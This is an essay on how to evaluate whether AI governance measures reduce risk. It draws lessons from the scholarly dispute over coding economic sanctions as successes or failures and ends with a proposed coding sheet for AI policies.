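# Evaluating whether AI governance interventions reduce risk: methods and lessons from economic sanctions

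## Why a prevented harm is hard to measure

AI governance interventions are the laws, rules, restrictions and promises by which governments and companies try to shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many address harms that happen every day, such as fraud or unfair hiring decisions, which evaluators can count. Others aim to prevent harms that are rare or have never happened, such as an epidemic that terrorists start with an AI model's help. When a policy against such an event succeeds, evaluators have nothing to observe, and they usually have nothing to observe when it fails either, because most years pass without a catastrophe whatever governments do.

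Interventions against such dangers take five main forms. Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to particular countries; the best known are the United States' controls on sales to China. Statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, place legal duties on those who develop or deploy AI. Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies are not legally bound to keep. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test and safeguard its most capable models. Restricted release means that a developer withholds a model or opens it only to chosen users. For example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for some months in 2019.

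To know what any of these achieved, an evaluator has to compare what happened with the counterfactual: what would have happened without the intervention, everything else being equal. History runs only once, so nobody observes the counterfactual, and a prevented harm exists nowhere else. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two worlds:

risk reduction = expected harm without the intervention − expected harm with it

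Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year. A policy that halves the chance to 1% reduces risk by 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is a large benefit, but the actual number of deaths is zero in 98 years out of 100 without the policy and in 99 with it.

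The reduction in risk from a policy is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it. Both quantities cover all harm, including any the policy itself causes. If a strict rule drives developers to a country with laxer ones, the added danger counts as harm with the policy. Because both quantities are expectations, a catastrophe can still happen under a policy that reduces risk.

### What a quiet record shows

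With the same invented figures, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 0.904, if the policy works, and 0.98^10, or 0.817, if it is useless. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.11, meaning that a clean decade is 1.11 times as probable if the policy works as if it is useless. Someone who began with even odds on whether the policy works should put the chance at about 52.5% after such a decade.

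Each further clean year multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. It takes about 227 clean years to reach a ratio of 10, which would raise a 50% probability that the policy is effective to about 91%. Even with the effective policy in place, the chance of 227 clean years in a row is only about 10%.

For small risks, the number of years without the harm needed for a ratio of 10 is roughly 2.3 divided by the absolute gap between the two yearly risks.

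| Yearly risk without the policy | Yearly risk with it | Clean years needed for a ratio of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | about 20 |
| 2% | 0% | about 114 |
| 2% | 1% | about 227 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 2,300 |

Even if a policy eliminated the 2% risk, it would take more than a century to show this way that the policy had worked. Changes in common harms can be detected much sooner. If AI-assisted frauds fell from 2,000 a month to 1,000 after a rule took effect, the drop would be visible within weeks, but evaluators would still have to find out whether the rule had caused it.

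A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than a clean year, but still weak. In any given year, a catastrophe is twice as probable under the useless policy as under the effective one, so observing one would double the odds that the policy is useless. It would take about 68 clean years to cancel that out. Even under the effective policy, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

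Measuring the policy's effect is harder than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the two risks as known and constant. In practice, nobody knows whether the yearly risk without the policy is 2% or far smaller. If it were one in 10,000 even without the policy, the probability of ten years without the harm would be 0.999, which is higher than under either of the other hypotheses. Ten years without the harm would therefore support the view that the danger was always negligible slightly more than the view that the policy worked. The risk is also not constant. AI systems change so much within a year or two that a ten-year record would pool models with little in common.

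Because a prevented harm is hard to measure, evaluators have to look for evidence other than the final harm. This difficulty doesn't count against the policies, and how much proof a government should want before it acts is a separate dispute.

### The steps between a rule and a harm

An evaluator can start by tracing the causal chain from a rule to compliance, changed behaviour, less exposure to danger and finally less harm. Suppose a statute requires developers to test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. For the statute to reduce harm, developers have to run the tests and respond to bad results by adding safeguards or holding the model back. People who want to make such a weapon must then find it harder to get help, from this model or any other, and some who would otherwise have succeeded must give up or fail.

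A statute's effect can shrink at every step. Suppose 90% of developers comply, half of those change what they release as a result, and the change removes 40% of the danger from each of their models. If all developers pose the same danger, the statute removes 18% of the total (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4). If nearly all the danger comes from the 10% who don't comply, it removes almost none, even though the compliance rate is still 90%.

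Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a division that is coarser but applies to any regulator. Coglianese's fullest account of it is in *Listening · Learning · Leading*, the Penn Program on Regulation's report on what makes a regulator excellent. The first part is the regulator's own organisation and activities, including its budget and staff, the rules it writes, and the inspections it carries out. These are meant to change the behaviour of the companies it regulates. That behaviour in turn affects outcomes, which Coglianese splits into substantive ones, such as fewer cases of asthma, and perceptual ones, such as public trust.

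Even perfect compliance with a rule does not guarantee a better outcome. The regulator may have misunderstood what causes the problem, or companies may find ways to obey the rule while still contributing to the problem. Coglianese gives the example of requiring airline passengers to show identification before they pass through security. Would-be terrorists can readily get false papers, so the check does little or nothing for safety, although it makes people feel safer. Similarly, an AI developer could run every test that a statute prescribes, but so half-heartedly that a dangerous model passes.

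Evaluators who cannot measure harm itself use proxy measures, such as compliance rates, test results and inspection scores. Metzenbaum (2015), a former head of performance management at the US Office of Management and Budget, describes compliance with environmental law as an intermediate objective on the way to fewer and less serious incidents. Metzenbaum also considers compliance a goal in its own right, since society values lawfulness. A high compliance rate can therefore be good for the rule of law without indicating whether risk has fallen.

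The danger with proxies is that people choose them for convenience. Coglianese calls this the lamppost problem, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. The Penn Program on Regulation report says, among other things, that a measure should be closely connected to what it stands for and hard to game. An AI test score can fail the first requirement if the test doesn't resemble any real attack, and the second if the developer has trained the model to pass it.

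Still, an evaluator can learn a lot from finding that early steps in the chain are missing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government disbanded the Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge of offshore drilling. As Coglianese points out, accidents can happen under the best of regulators, so the explosion alone did not show that the agency had regulated badly. But investigators found that unannounced inspections had fallen sharply, that the agency had not analysed critical safety data for a decade, and that it had never required independent tests of blowout preventers despite evidence of problems with them. An evaluator could have discovered most of this before the explosion. A rule cannot reduce risk through inspection or compliance if nobody inspects or complies, though full compliance would show only that it may be reducing risk.

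In *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence*, Coglianese (2015) asks whether a regulator that sees outcomes improve should find out why or simply declare success and move on. Malcolm Sparrow, another scholar of regulation, has written that agencies "should not feel obligated to prove causality." Coglianese concedes that nobody can run a causal study of everything and that the practical question is which effects to study, and when. But he firmly holds that measuring only the regulator's work or only conditions in the world is insufficient, because only a study that links the two can establish whether a regulation works.

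Sparrow's advice is reasonable for common harms, because an agency that attacks a problem and sees it shrink has some evidence that its work helped, even without a formal study. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the agency can't observe such a decline, and a formal study may not help either. Formal studies compare outcomes between groups, either by randomly assigning who is subject to the rule or by using a statistical method that imitates random assignment. If no group has suffered a catastrophe, the comparison can't show whether the rule made one less likely. For AI, causal studies are therefore most feasible at the earlier links, where there are outcomes to compare, such as whether inspections change what developers do or whether a safeguard stops people from completing a dangerous task.

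### What indices of AI governance count

Most published indices of AI governance measure only the start of the chain from intervention to reduced risk. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), tracks national AI strategies and the passage of bills. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country, followed by South Korea with 17. American state legislatures passed 150 AI bills in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

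Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the national count and describes the method behind it. The compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then sort the results with AI-based text analysis and manual checks. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it has. Our World in Data warns that the number of laws does not capture their importance, since one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. A law relaxing developers' duties would also presumably add one to the total, just as a law tightening them would. Stanford HAI describes US federal policy as shifting toward deregulation while the states passed a record number of bills.

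The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, takes a broader approach with its OECD.AI Index. The index combines many indicators to measure a country's AI capabilities and its progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI. But it focuses on the OECD's policy advice to governments, and a government can follow all of that advice without establishing whether anyone is safer.

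Esty (2015), a former head of Connecticut's environmental agency, rejects this way of measuring progress for regulation in general. Esty treats laws passed, regulations written and staff hired as inputs, and argues that progress has to show in changed behaviour and results on the ground. The indices understandably count inputs anyway, because a statute is public and dated, and anyone can find it online the day it passes. Evidence about behaviour is largely held inside companies and takes years to build up, and evidence about catastrophic harm may never build up, as the arithmetic above shows. Counts of laws show where governments are active, but they are close to worthless as measures of risk reduction.

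Evaluations are scarce in other policy fields too. Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, found them "remarkably scarce" relative to the number of environmental policy decisions, even though the field had decades of rules to study and instruments can measure pollution. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports a similar complaint from the OECD, which wanted governments to do more to find out which of their rulemaking procedures advance policy goals.

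### The comparison with economic sanctions

Researchers who study economic sanctions have argued for decades over how to tell whether a policy worked when they cannot observe what would have happened without it. Governments use sanctions when they deliberately withdraw, or threaten to withdraw, ordinary trade or financial relations with another country for foreign policy purposes. Sanctions include trade embargoes, freezes on foreign assets and bans on exporting particular technologies. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) explains that they are meant to raise the cost of an objectionable policy above what the policy is worth to the target.

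That logic is also a causal chain, and its early steps can succeed while later ones fail. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's access to credit and military goods but exempted oil. Italy's economy suffered, but the conquest went ahead. Iacoviello therefore distinguishes economic success, meaning damage to the target's economy, from political success, meaning a change in what the target does. Sanctions damage economies fairly reliably. By one estimate that Iacoviello cites, comprehensive sanctions lower the target's GDP by about two percentage points a year. Political success is much harder to achieve. Judging sanctions by GDP alone would be the same mistake as judging an AI statute by its compliance rate.

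The exchange rate is a misleading proxy for whether sanctions are working, though commentators often treat a fall in the target's currency as a sign that they are. In theoretical work by the economists Oleg Itskhoki and Dmitry Mukhin, which Iacoviello summarises, sanctions that limit a country's exports weaken its currency, while sanctions that limit its imports strengthen it. The exchange rate therefore reflects the kind of sanctions governments chose.

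Other difficulties in studying sanctions apply more directly to AI. Researchers have had to decide what counts as a success and how to treat cases where a government changes its aims partway through. They have also had to account for threats that work. If a target gives in before sanctions are imposed, its case can drop out of the data, much as a disaster that a safety rule prevents never enters an incident database.

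The most serious limit of the comparison with sanctions is that a policy against AI catastrophes is meant to keep something from ever happening, so its success would leave evaluators no event to explain. Sanctions usually come with a demand, such as that an army withdraw or a government release prisoners, and observers can check whether the target met it. They may still disagree about the cause, since military pressure or domestic politics could have produced the same concession. The closest parallel is sanctions meant to deter a future act, which are hard to judge for the same reason as AI policy.

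Sanctions mostly target foreign states, which can hide their reasoning and turn to other trading partners, whereas most AI rules apply to companies within the regulator's reach. A regulator with the right legal powers can demand these companies' records, inspect them and fine them, so evaluating AI policy may be easier. Chip export controls are the exception because they target a foreign state, but they fit the classic model of sanctions badly. Iacoviello notes that there is little expectation that the controls on China's access to advanced chip-making technology will be lifted soon, whatever China does. Evaluators cannot judge the controls by whether China concedes if there is no demand it could meet.

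AI governance also offers fewer cases to study than sanctions do. Iacoviello reports that the Global Sanctions Database had more than 500 active cases in 2023. With hundreds of cases, researchers can calculate success rates and ask whether sanctions by many countries do better than sanctions by one. Only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and the policies that bind them are few and recent, so evaluators of AI policy will have to rely much more on close study of single cases and on experiments. Even with many cases, researchers have not agreed about sanctions. In one well-known count, sanctions succeeded in 34% of episodes, but a critic who reviewed the same episodes accepted only five of the successes.

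## Coding sanctions cases as successes or failures

The 34% figure comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who published the first large database of sanctions cases in 1985. In their second edition, published in 1990, they counted 40 successes among 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. The critic, Robert Pape, then a political scientist at Dartmouth College, re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and counted five as successes. Both sides used case coding, which means assigning historical episodes to categories, such as success or failure, by written rules. They disagreed about some of the history, but much of the gap between 40 and five comes from differences in their rules.

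### Two scores and a pass mark

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave every case two scores. The policy result measures how far the country imposing the sanctions (the sender) got what it wanted, and the sanctions contribution measures how much the sanctions contributed to that result.

| Score | Policy result | Sanctions contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Failed | Zero or negative |
| 2 | Unclear but possibly positive | Minor |
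| 3 | Somewhat successful | Modest |
| 4 | Successful | Significant |

A case counts as a success if its score for the sender's result, multiplied by its score for the contribution of sanctions, is at least 9. Neither score goes above 4, so the product can reach 9 only if both scores are at least 3. A sender that got everything it wanted with minor help from sanctions scores 4 × 2 = 8, which is a failure. The multiplication therefore adds nothing to the verdict, which depends only on whether both scores are at least 3. The product can also hide differences, because 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 both make 4. In the first case the sender got everything it wanted without any help from sanctions, and in the second it is unclear whether the sender gained anything.

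The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) gives Haiti a policy result of 4, because General Raul Cédras lost power, as the United States and the United Nations had wanted. But it rates the contribution of sanctions at 1, because they drove desperate migrants toward the United States. The product is 4, which counts as a failure. South Africa also gets a policy result of 4, because apartheid ended, but the contribution of sanctions is rated 3, so the product is 12 and the case counts as a success.

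Hufbauer and colleagues relied heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each episode when assigning these scores, and they concede that the assessments involve "a good deal of subjective evaluation." Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, calls the study's evidence very limited, often selective and mostly drawn from secondary sources.

The 1990 edition gives these rates by type of goal:

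| Sender's goal | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest policy change, such as on human rights | 17 | 34 | 33% |
| Destabilising the target's government | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| Weakening the target's military | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Other major policy change | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| All | 41 | 79 | 34% |

The totals come to 120 because the authors entered five cases under two goals, and one of those five was a success.

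The third edition extends the database to 174 cases and 204 observations, since a case with several goals, phases or targets can count more than once. In its preface C. Fred Bergsten, the director of the institute that published it, recalls that the original study found success in about a third of cases and calls its conclusions robust. For modest goals, however, the success rate rose from 33% to 51%, or 22 successes in 43 observations. The number of modest cases fell from 51 to 43 while the database grew, so the third edition must have moved or dropped some old ones. The two rates therefore describe different sets of cases, and the rise doesn't show that sanctions had become better at winning modest concessions. The wording of the scale also changed, with a contribution score of 3 meaning "modest" in 1990 and "substantial" in 2007.

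### Pape's recount

Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender threatened or applied the sanctions before the target changed course, and no other explanation for the change is more credible.

The third condition needs its own rules because governments often use sanctions and force together. If an army conquers the target, Pape always credits force, because a government that fights until it loses has not yielded to economic pressure. If plotters overthrow the target's government, he credits sanctions only if the sender gave the plotters neither direct assurances nor the means to succeed. If the target gives in long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he assumes the threat caused the concession unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. If economic and military pressure came within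 days of each other and no such statements survive, he codes the case as indeterminate.

By these rules Pape sorts the 40 successes into five groups:

- **Force decided 18.** Six targets lost wars, seven gave way to military threats and five fell to coups or assassinations that foreign governments had sponsored. India's army, for example, conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948.
- **Eight targets made no real concession.** When Arab states cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, neither country changed its policy toward Israel.
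- **Six were trade disputes.** In four of them the sender only wanted compensation for property that the target had seized.
- **Three were indeterminate.** The Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 when it was losing the war there and the United States was also threatening its aid.
- **Five were successes.** The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant, Canada left its embassy in Tel Aviv, El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in prison, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China.

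Even some of the five successes are doubtful. Pape finds no evidence that the Soviet Union or El Salvador wanted to do anything other than what the sender asked. He credits sanctions for the outcome in South Korea only because he lacks firm documentary evidence for other explanations.

Applying his rules one at a time shows how much each matters.

| Step | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
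| Original coding | 40 | 115 | 35% |
| Drop the six trade disputes | 34 | 109 | 31% |
| Set aside the three indeterminate cases | 31 | 106 | 29% |
| Count the eight without real concessions as failures | 23 | 106 | 22% |
| Count the 18 that force decided as failures | 5 | 106 | 5% |

(The first rate is 35% rather than 34% because this table counts each case once.)

The last step accounts for 17 of the 30 percentage points lost. It would still be the largest step if taken first, cutting the rate from 35% to 19%. It deals with shared causes by giving sanctions no credit when force is the better explanation, however much the sanctions helped. Two of the three indeterminate cases also depend on how shared causes are treated. For his own final count, Pape also removes wartime blockades, other trade disputes, embargoes on strategic goods and duplicates from the whole database, which leaves 85 valid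 cases and a success rate of 6%.

The recount also changes which goals look achievable. In the 1990 coding, sanctions did best at destabilising governments, with 11 successes. Pape attributes nine of those to force, classes one as a trade dispute and puts one in the indeterminate group, so none still counts as a success. Four of the five successes he accepts involved modest goals. This pattern makes sense, because senders who want to topple a government tend to use covert or military means as well, while those who want a prisoner freed seldom do. In the third edition, Hufbauer and colleagues found such companion measures in only seven of the 43 modest-goal observations, and more often in failures than in successes, so at most three of the 22 successes involved them. Removing all three would still leave 19 successes in 43 observations, or 44%, although Pape's other rules might remove more.

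Pape looked for false successes among the 40 but not for false failures among the other 75, so his recount could only lower the number of successes. If 5% of those 75 were really successes, his total would rise by about four, nearly doubling. Jentleson considers false failures the bigger problem. Sanctions may have had their intended effect while another part of the sender's strategy failed, or they may have failed only because governments applied them badly.

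### Rhodesia under both codings

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain, which had planned to bring in majority rule. Britain banned almost all trade with the country, and the UN Security Council called on other states to do the same. The white government gave up power in December 1979.

For years scholars cited Rhodesia as proof that sanctions fail, and anyone coding the case in 1975 would have had to call it a failure. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, writing after 1979, counted it as a success, so they must have scored both the policy result and the sanctions' contribution to it at 3 or more. Pape accepts that white rule ended but credits the guerrilla war. With Chinese and Soviet help and bases in Mozambique, the guerrillas grew from fewer than 100 fighters in the early 1970s to about 5,000 by 1977 and 50,000 by late 1979.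 The government eventually drafted up to half of the white workforce into its security forces, which damaged the economy.

Defenders of the sanctions argue that they weakened the economy and left more black Rhodesians unemployed and willing to join the guerrillas. Pape answers that black employment grew by 44.1% between 1965 and 1975, slightly faster than the black population. The economy shrank by 5% in the first year of sanctions but then grew by almost 8% a year until 1974.

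The employment figures are good evidence against the recruitment theory, at least up to 1975. The growth figures are weaker evidence that sanctions did little harm, because an economy growing by 8% a year might have grown faster without them. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), Rhodesia's attorney general told parliament that exports had fallen from £165 million in 1965 to £100 million in 1967. In the 1990 study, sanctions cost Rhodesia an estimated 13% of its national product, the second-highest figure among the study's 40 successes. Pape uses that estimate elsewhere in the same article.

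Historians still disagree sharply about how far sanctions brought the Rhodesian government to the Lancaster House talks that ended the conflict, according to Mlambo, a historian at the University of Pretoria. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, took a pessimistic view of the sanctions in a classic 1967 article. Schneider, reviewing that article almost 60 years later, still calls its verdict contentious.

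Better history would settle the coding in some cases but not in others:

| What the sanctions did | Contribution rule (Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott) | Rival-explanation rule (Pape) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or nothing | Failure | Failure |
| Helped substantially, but the war was the main cause | Success | Failure |
| Would have been enough alone, as would the war | Success | Indeterminate |
| Were the main cause | Success | Success |

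If Pape is right that the sanctions barely mattered, Rhodesia counts as a failure under both rules, and the 1990 study contains a factual error. In the second and third rows, the two codings would differ even if historians agreed on every event.

Neither rule accounts for how much the sender demanded. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, argues that results should carry more weight when the task is harder, as they do in competitive diving. Sanctions on Rhodesia demanded that a ruling minority surrender power, which is about as hard a demand as any, yet under either rule a success there counts the same as the release of six prisoners.

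### Which disagreements were about facts

Elliott replied to Pape in *International Security* in 1998. She argued that he had mistaken the study's aim, which was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, not whether they caused them. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

Elliott is right that a contribution score of 3 has never required sanctions to decide the outcome, and the third edition states this explicitly. But her distinction matters less than it seems to, because contributing to an outcome is also a way of causing it. To say that sanctions contributed, a coder has to believe that without them the target would have conceded less, later or with lower probability. This counterfactual claim needs evidence just as a claim of sole causation does.

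Pape's stricter rule suits the separate question of whether sanctions can replace force. Hufbauer and Schott invited that question when they told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably drive Iraq out of Kuwait within one to two years. A case in which military force achieved the goal is poor evidence for such a forecast, even if sanctions helped the army. The 34% figure is therefore a defensible estimate of how often sanctions played a real part in a success, but it is misleading as an estimate of how often they succeed alone.

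Baldwin suspects that scholars of sanctions talk past one another because they ask different questions. That explains fairly well why Pape and Hufbauer and colleagues disagree about trade disputes. Both knew that Mexico had seized foreign property in 1938 and that the sanctioning countries wanted compensation. Pape calls this commerce, while Hufbauer and colleagues keep expropriation cases because the disputes were often political and ideological too. A similar choice about what to include affects chip export controls. The third edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study generally leaves out controls on weapons and related goods, and in most cases it doesn't score whether they blocked the exports they targeted.

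In most of the eight cases without concessions, the dispute is about facts, which Elliott's distinction cannot settle. If Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop, as Pape reports, the promise was not a success under any definition of contribution. The same is true of India in 1965, which had already decided on the farm policies that the United States demanded.

Some of the 18 force cases are easier to code than others. Nobody doubts that India's army conquered Hyderabad, so the only question is how much sanctions contributed. The coding of the 1956 Suez crisis depends on how one reads a few documents. After Britain and France invaded Egypt, the Soviet Union hinted at a rocket attack on Britain, and a day later the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed for oil. Because the two threats came so close together, Pape's rules require statements from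 the time to show which one mattered. He relies on a secret telegram to President Eisenhower in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, expressed fear of a major war but did not mention money.

Those who credit American economic pressure rely on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister, who recalled that the country had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week. Pape found that Treasury records put the loss at $85 million, which badly damages Macmillan's account. But Eden's telegram is weaker evidence than Pape suggests. Eden sent it to Eisenhower, who had been pressing him, a day after agreeing to the ceasefire, and he had reason to stress the Soviet danger. He had also told the French prime minister that he could not go on without the United States, which fits either explanation. Under Pape's own rules, it seems safer to code the case as "indeterminate".

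Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had used their data to advise governments on how to make sanctions work. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) reanalysed the data with ordered logit, a statistical method for ranked outcomes, and found that most of the relationships behind the advice were not statistically significant. Two of the relationships held only under certain conditions. International cooperation was associated with less success only when no international organisation was involved, and help to the target from countries trying to undermine the sanctions made a difference only if the target had depended on the sender for its imports.

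A weak relationship in about 115 cases may be real, since small effects are hard to detect in so few cases. But the advice needed stronger evidence, and Drury's criticism would apply even if every case were coded correctly. Adopting Pape's codes would make such analysis even harder, because with only five successes, almost any pattern would depend on one or two cases. For example, Pape found a success rate of 25% among targets that lost at least 4.6% of their national product, counting one doubtful case as a success. Raising the threshold to 5.2% would reduce the rate to zero.

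### A coding sheet for AI policies

Researchers coding AI policies can use methods from both sides. The sheet below records the two scores separately, as Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott did. It also includes Pape's search for rival explanations and his option of leaving a case undecided.

| Entry | What the coder writes | Sanctions case that shows the need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | What it required, from what date, and whether anyone enforced it | The United States got a loan to Nicaragua postponed in 1978, but the lender approved it months later |
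| Outcome, 1 to 4 | How far one named result came about by a stated date | Rhodesia was a failure in 1975 and arguably a success by 1980 |
| Contribution, 1 to 4 | How much of that result would have been missing without the policy | India had already chosen the farm policies that the United States demanded |
| Rival explanations | Every other plausible cause, with its timing and the evidence for and against | American money and Soviet rockets at Suez |
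| Indeterminate | Which score the coder cannot give, and what evidence is missing | Japan and the European Community promised in 1977 not to pass on Canadian uranium, but nothing shows that they ever had |

For policies meant to prevent AI catastrophes, the coded outcome has to be an earlier step in the causal chain, such as a change in developers' behavior, and coders should state which step they chose.

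In the earlier example of a statute that requires tests for biological-weapons risks, three of ten developers ran such tests before the statute, and eight did two years later. The outcome deserves at least a 3. But if three of the five developers that started testing had announced their plans before anyone proposed the statute, and a large customer began to demand test results in the same year, the statute could have caused at most two of the five to start, and perhaps neither. Scoring only the outcome would credit it with all five. A coder might give the contribution a 2, or write "indeterminate" and note that the two developers' internal records would settle the question.

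Two people should code each case from the same documents without seeing each other's scores, then report how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If each calls half of 20 policies successes, they will agree on about ten by chance. If they actually agree on 16, a common measure called Cohen's kappa gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. High agreement shows that the coding rules are clear, but the codes may still be wrong if both coders trust the same misleading source. That is a real danger with AI policies, because many available accounts come from the companies concerned or from the governments that wrote the policies. Coders should also check apparent failures as carefully as apparent successes, which Pape did not do.

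Finally, researchers should publish the results under more than one rule for counting successes. Suppose 12 of 20 policies have a good outcome. The policy clearly made a substantial contribution in seven of those cases and did not in two, and the other three are indeterminate. Only two of the seven outcomes have no better explanation than the policy.

| Rule | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
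| Good outcome, whatever the cause | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Good outcome and a substantial contribution | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| Good outcome and no better explanation | 2 | 17 | 12% |

The last two rows exclude the three indeterminate cases. Counting them as failures would put the success rate in the middle row at 35%, and counting them as successes would put it at 50%. A government deciding whether a policy is worth having as one of several measures needs the middle row. A government that plans to rely on the policy alone needs the last row. AI policies will often score poorly on that measure, because customers, insurers, other countries' laws and new technical methods also influence developers at the same time.

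## Judging a policy whose goals change

Coders have to decide which goal to judge a policy against before they can score its result. That is difficult when the goal changes while the policy is in force, as has happened with sanctions, chip export controls and companies' safety frameworks. Goal drift is a change in what people say a policy is for, and so in what counts as its success. It can change a policy's score from failure to success, or the reverse, without any change in the facts.

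Whether a policy reduces risk doesn't depend on anyone's stated goal, but evaluators can seldom measure risk reduction, so they often judge the policy by whether it met its goals. The people who set the goals can then influence the result of the evaluation.

### The changing aims of the Iraq sanctions

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq to make it withdraw. Iraq stayed until a military coalition drove its army out in February 1991. In April the Council kept the sanctions but set new conditions for lifting them, including the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Cortright and Lopez (1999), in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, count eight conditions.

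More aims followed. In 1995 the Council created the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, a declared aim of American policy, though the UN never adopted that aim. Brent Scowcroft, the US national security adviser when the sanctions began, later recalled that they were meant to stop Hussein from threatening the region, a much broader aim than getting his army out of Kuwait. The sanctions stayed largely in force until May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown Hussein.

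| Aim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make Iraq leave Kuwait | August 1990 | Iraq stayed until an army expelled it | Failure |
| Eliminate its weapons of mass destruction | April 1991 | Searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion | Success, shared with the weapons inspectors |
| Stop it rebuilding its armed forces | 1991 onwards | Iraq never rebuilt what it lost in the 1991 war | Success |
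| Feed Iraqis despite the embargo | April 1995 | Food began to arrive in March 1997, but malnutrition persisted | Partial success |
| Remove Hussein (US aim only) | October 1998 | Hussein ruled until the invasion | Failure |

The five verdicts are compatible, so someone who reports only one of them can call the sanctions a success or a failure without saying anything false. Dobbins (2004), in *'Oil for Food' Worked*, judged the oil-for-food programme by whether it fed Iraqis and kept Hussein from rearming, and found that it had done both.

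Opinion about the Iraq sanctions as a whole reversed after the invasion. In These Times' *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* recalls that they had few supporters by the late 1990s. Hawks thought them weak, and the left condemned the suffering they caused. When the invaders found no weapons of mass destruction, Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued that the sanctions had worked. Notre Dame News' *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs* reports that they credited the sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections and blocking the materials it needed for such weapons.

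Part of that reversal came from new evidence, which is a good reason to change a verdict. Before 2003, outsiders could not be sure that the weapons were gone. The rest came from judging the sanctions by whether Iraq had disarmed. In 1999, the same two scholars had argued that the sanctions had achieved their aims, but they also thought the harm to Iraqis and the UN by then far outweighed the gains, and they wanted the Council to suspend the sanctions.

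Goal drift can also make a policy less effective. If Hussein believed that the United States would keep the sanctions until he fell from power, he had less reason to meet the conditions for lifting them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that targets are more likely to wait sanctions out when they see that the senders' demands are ambiguous.

### Baldwin and Pape on what counts as success

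Even when a policy's goal stays fixed, scholars disagree about whether it can partly succeed without changing the target's behaviour. Baldwin thinks it can, if it makes defiance expensive. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an attacker buys a bullet and the intended victim buys a bulletproof vest. The attacker has wasted the money unless the vest was expensive, in which case the attacker has imposed a real cost on the victim.

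Baldwin also counts the signals that sanctions send when judging whether they worked. In 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The United States gave up sales to do this, so the embargo expressed disapproval more credibly than a diplomatic protest would have. Baldwin argues that sanctions on Iraq could start at once, while the coalition was still assembling its army, and that they made the later attack easier. He therefore rejects the common view that sanctions failed and force succeeded.

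Pape, whose recount accepted only five successes, objects first that different goals need different theories. Knowing that sanctions raise a president's standing in the polls tells us little about whether they will change a foreign government's behaviour. His second objection is that if merely imposing sanctions counts as success, no evidence could refute the claim that sanctions work.

The second objection is right about merely imposing sanctions, but it doesn't defeat the bullet-and-vest argument. Sanctions can fail to cause much economic loss, for example if the target quickly finds another supplier, and researchers can measure that loss and find it trivial. They can also test signals, though less easily, by checking whether the governments that were meant to notice changed their plans. The first objection seems stronger when someone adds these effects together, because a large economic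 loss could then hide the fact that the target conceded nothing.

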